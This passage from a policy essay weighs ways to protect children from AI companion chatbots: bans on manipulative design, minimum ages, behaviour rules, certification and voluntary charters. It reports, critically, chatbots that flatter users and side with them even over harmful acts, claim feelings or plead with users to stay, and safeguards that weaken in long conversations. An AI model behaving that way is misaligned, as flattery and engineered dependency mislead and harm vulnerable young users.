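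A narrower ban avoids part of this problem. Save the Children describes a coalition of campaigners that wants governments to prohibit manipulative design, especially practices that exploit children's vulnerabilities or encourage dependency. In a joint statement, 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's digital rights organisation, objects to systems designed to maximise engagement. Banning such design is more workable than banning companionship because it amounts to a rule, backed by a penalty, about what a product may do to keep a child talking.

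### Should there be a minimum age?

Common Sense Media, one of iRAISE's founding participants, recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Enforcing such a limit requires age assurance, which is any method a service uses to check or estimate a user's age.

French officials' arguments for age limits have mainly concerned social media. In Context's October 2025 *Q&A*, the president's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, said that people at first thought social media was harmless and only later discovered the risks to children. She wanted governments to act earlier on AI. Le Hénanff has conceded that some children will get around an age limit, but compares it to the rules on alcohol and tobacco, which set a social norm even though some teenagers break them.

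Her comparison has some merit, but a shopkeeper can check an identity card without keeping any data from it. Online, asking for a date of birth stops very few people, while requiring a face scan or an identity document means collecting sensitive data from adults as well as children. The G7 digital ministers (2026) list privacy and freedom of expression alongside safety among their aims for protecting minors online, and strict age checks can make these aims conflict.

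Social media platforms also argue that bans push teenagers towards unregulated alternatives. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the risk is real for AI companions, because a sixteen-year-old whom Character.AI turns away might find a smaller service with no age check or crisis protocol.

An age limit is therefore easier to defend for an app that sells romantic or sexual role-play than for a general chatbot, because a teenager loses little by waiting to use a role-play app.

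### Limits on how chatbots behave

Design rules would let young people keep using chatbots but change how the chatbots behave. The rules might forbid a chatbot to claim to have feelings or plead with a user to stay, and require it to direct a child in crisis to human help.

Two of the French commission's three co-chairs have publicly explained the concern. The psychiatrist Raphaël Gaillard told Agence France-Presse that these systems are always available and that their only purpose is to keep people online. According to Colombain (2026) in *Intelligence artificielle générative*, the AI researcher Serena Villata thinks that companions always agree with their users and that emotional dependence is the real problem.

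A study of eleven models, described in Le Courrier de France, gives some support to the worry about flattery. The models took the user's side far more often than people did, even when the user described doing something harmful, and users who received approval wanted to come back. A company that makes its chatbot disagree more often may therefore lose business to one that does not, which is a good reason for a rule that binds every company.

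Such a rule could go too far. If it makes a chatbot so cold that a lonely boy stops using it, he may be no safer, particularly if he has nobody else to confide in. The commission also applies the word "excessive" to both flattery and human-like behaviour, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever writes the rules.

Regulators could begin with behaviour that is easy to recognise and does little for the child, such as a chatbot saying "I missed you" or inventing a childhood. A chatbot can listen patiently without doing either. An inspector could hold a thousand test conversations and count how often these behaviours appear. Many of the conversations could be long, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations.

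### Certification and the case for children's products

Companies usually release a product before the public discovers its faults. Certification would reverse that order. The coalition that Save the Children describes wants companies to show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them, and it wants meaningful penalties for companies that break the rules.

Testing on this scale is already possible. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2026, a member of Kora Benchmark, a nonprofit that tests AI models for child safety, said the group had evaluated 39 models and 11 apps against 26 risks, using more than 100,000 conversations. The models scored 39% on average, but scores ranged from 6% to 70%. The range suggests that the worst models are unsafe partly because their makers have not adopted protections that other makers already use.

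She also said that some providers' newer models had become less safe. A certificate could therefore be out of date within months, which supports the commission's call for evaluation after release as well as before. These tests also measure only what a chatbot says. A product could pass them all and still leave children lonelier after two years, though parents might take the certificate as a promise that it would not.

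Cédric O supports certification and has a commercial interest in AI for children. A former French minister for digital affairs and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, he is now a co-founder of Mallow, a screenless speaker that plays interactive audio games with children aged 4 to 10. Children answer quizzes, solve mysteries and talk to characters in stories. He argues that adults built today's models for adults, using data from adults, so the models often misunderstand children's voices and may give children unsuitable responses.

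Mallow's makers decided not to create an imaginary friend. Each game has a definite goal, and if a child calls the character her best friend, it reminds her that it is imaginary. The reminder alone may not achieve much, given Cerioli's point about disclaimers. The goal probably matters more, because solving the mystery ends the game, while a conversation with a companion has no natural end.

O says that more than 300 children have tried the system in about 6,000 sessions, for nearly 1,000 hours of play. That averages around 20 ten-minute sessions per child, which is enough to improve speech recognition and catch bad replies, but not to learn much about what happens to a child who plays every day for a year.

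He also estimates that Mallow is ten to a hundred times safer than the products on sale now. Outsiders would need to test that claim, since he profits if parents believe it. Certification could also help his business by giving parents a reason to choose Mallow over a cheaper toy. His support for certification still deserves some credit, because Mallow would have to pass the same tests.

### Can voluntary commitments work?

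Companies can adopt voluntary commitments quickly and apply them in every country at once, while a law applies only within its jurisdiction. Such commitments may also give researchers evidence they cannot obtain alone. The main providers train their models on users' conversations by default, according to Le Courrier de France, so they already hold records of how young people talk to chatbots. If the charter's commitment to independent research gave outside scientists access to these records, with proper privacy protection, it could be more useful than the charter's principles.

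A company can leave a voluntary scheme, or do very little within it, when a promise starts to cost money. If companies need to test their products only "where relevant", a company that wants to launch a product also decides whether to test it. Stanciuc reports that the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety group, said the separate Paris Call lacked a means of enforcement. The same criticism would apply to a children's charter without penalties.

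### Where everyone.AI stands

The proposals everyone.AI has published or co-published combine design rules with voluntary commitments. Under the founding principles of iRAISE, companies should centre AI development on children's needs, use transparent practices and provide appropriate human oversight. Cerioli's criticism of affectionate chatbot replies supports the case for design rules.

In its 2024 report, everyone.AI also calls for regulation, although elsewhere it prefers ethical developers. A limited search found no call from the organisation for a ban on companions, a general minimum age or compulsory certification, and no statement by Renard on any of these policies. Based on the published record, everyone.AI asks less of companies than the French commission or the campaigners do.

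I also found no published criticism of everyone.AI for working with the companies it advises. The concern would be that it demands less of them because it needs their cooperation. However, iRAISE lists CeSIA as a member, and CeSIA criticised a text that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. It is harder to know whether everyone.AI would do the same. A good test would be whether it publishes, by name, how its partners' chatbots reply when a teenager calls them a best friend.
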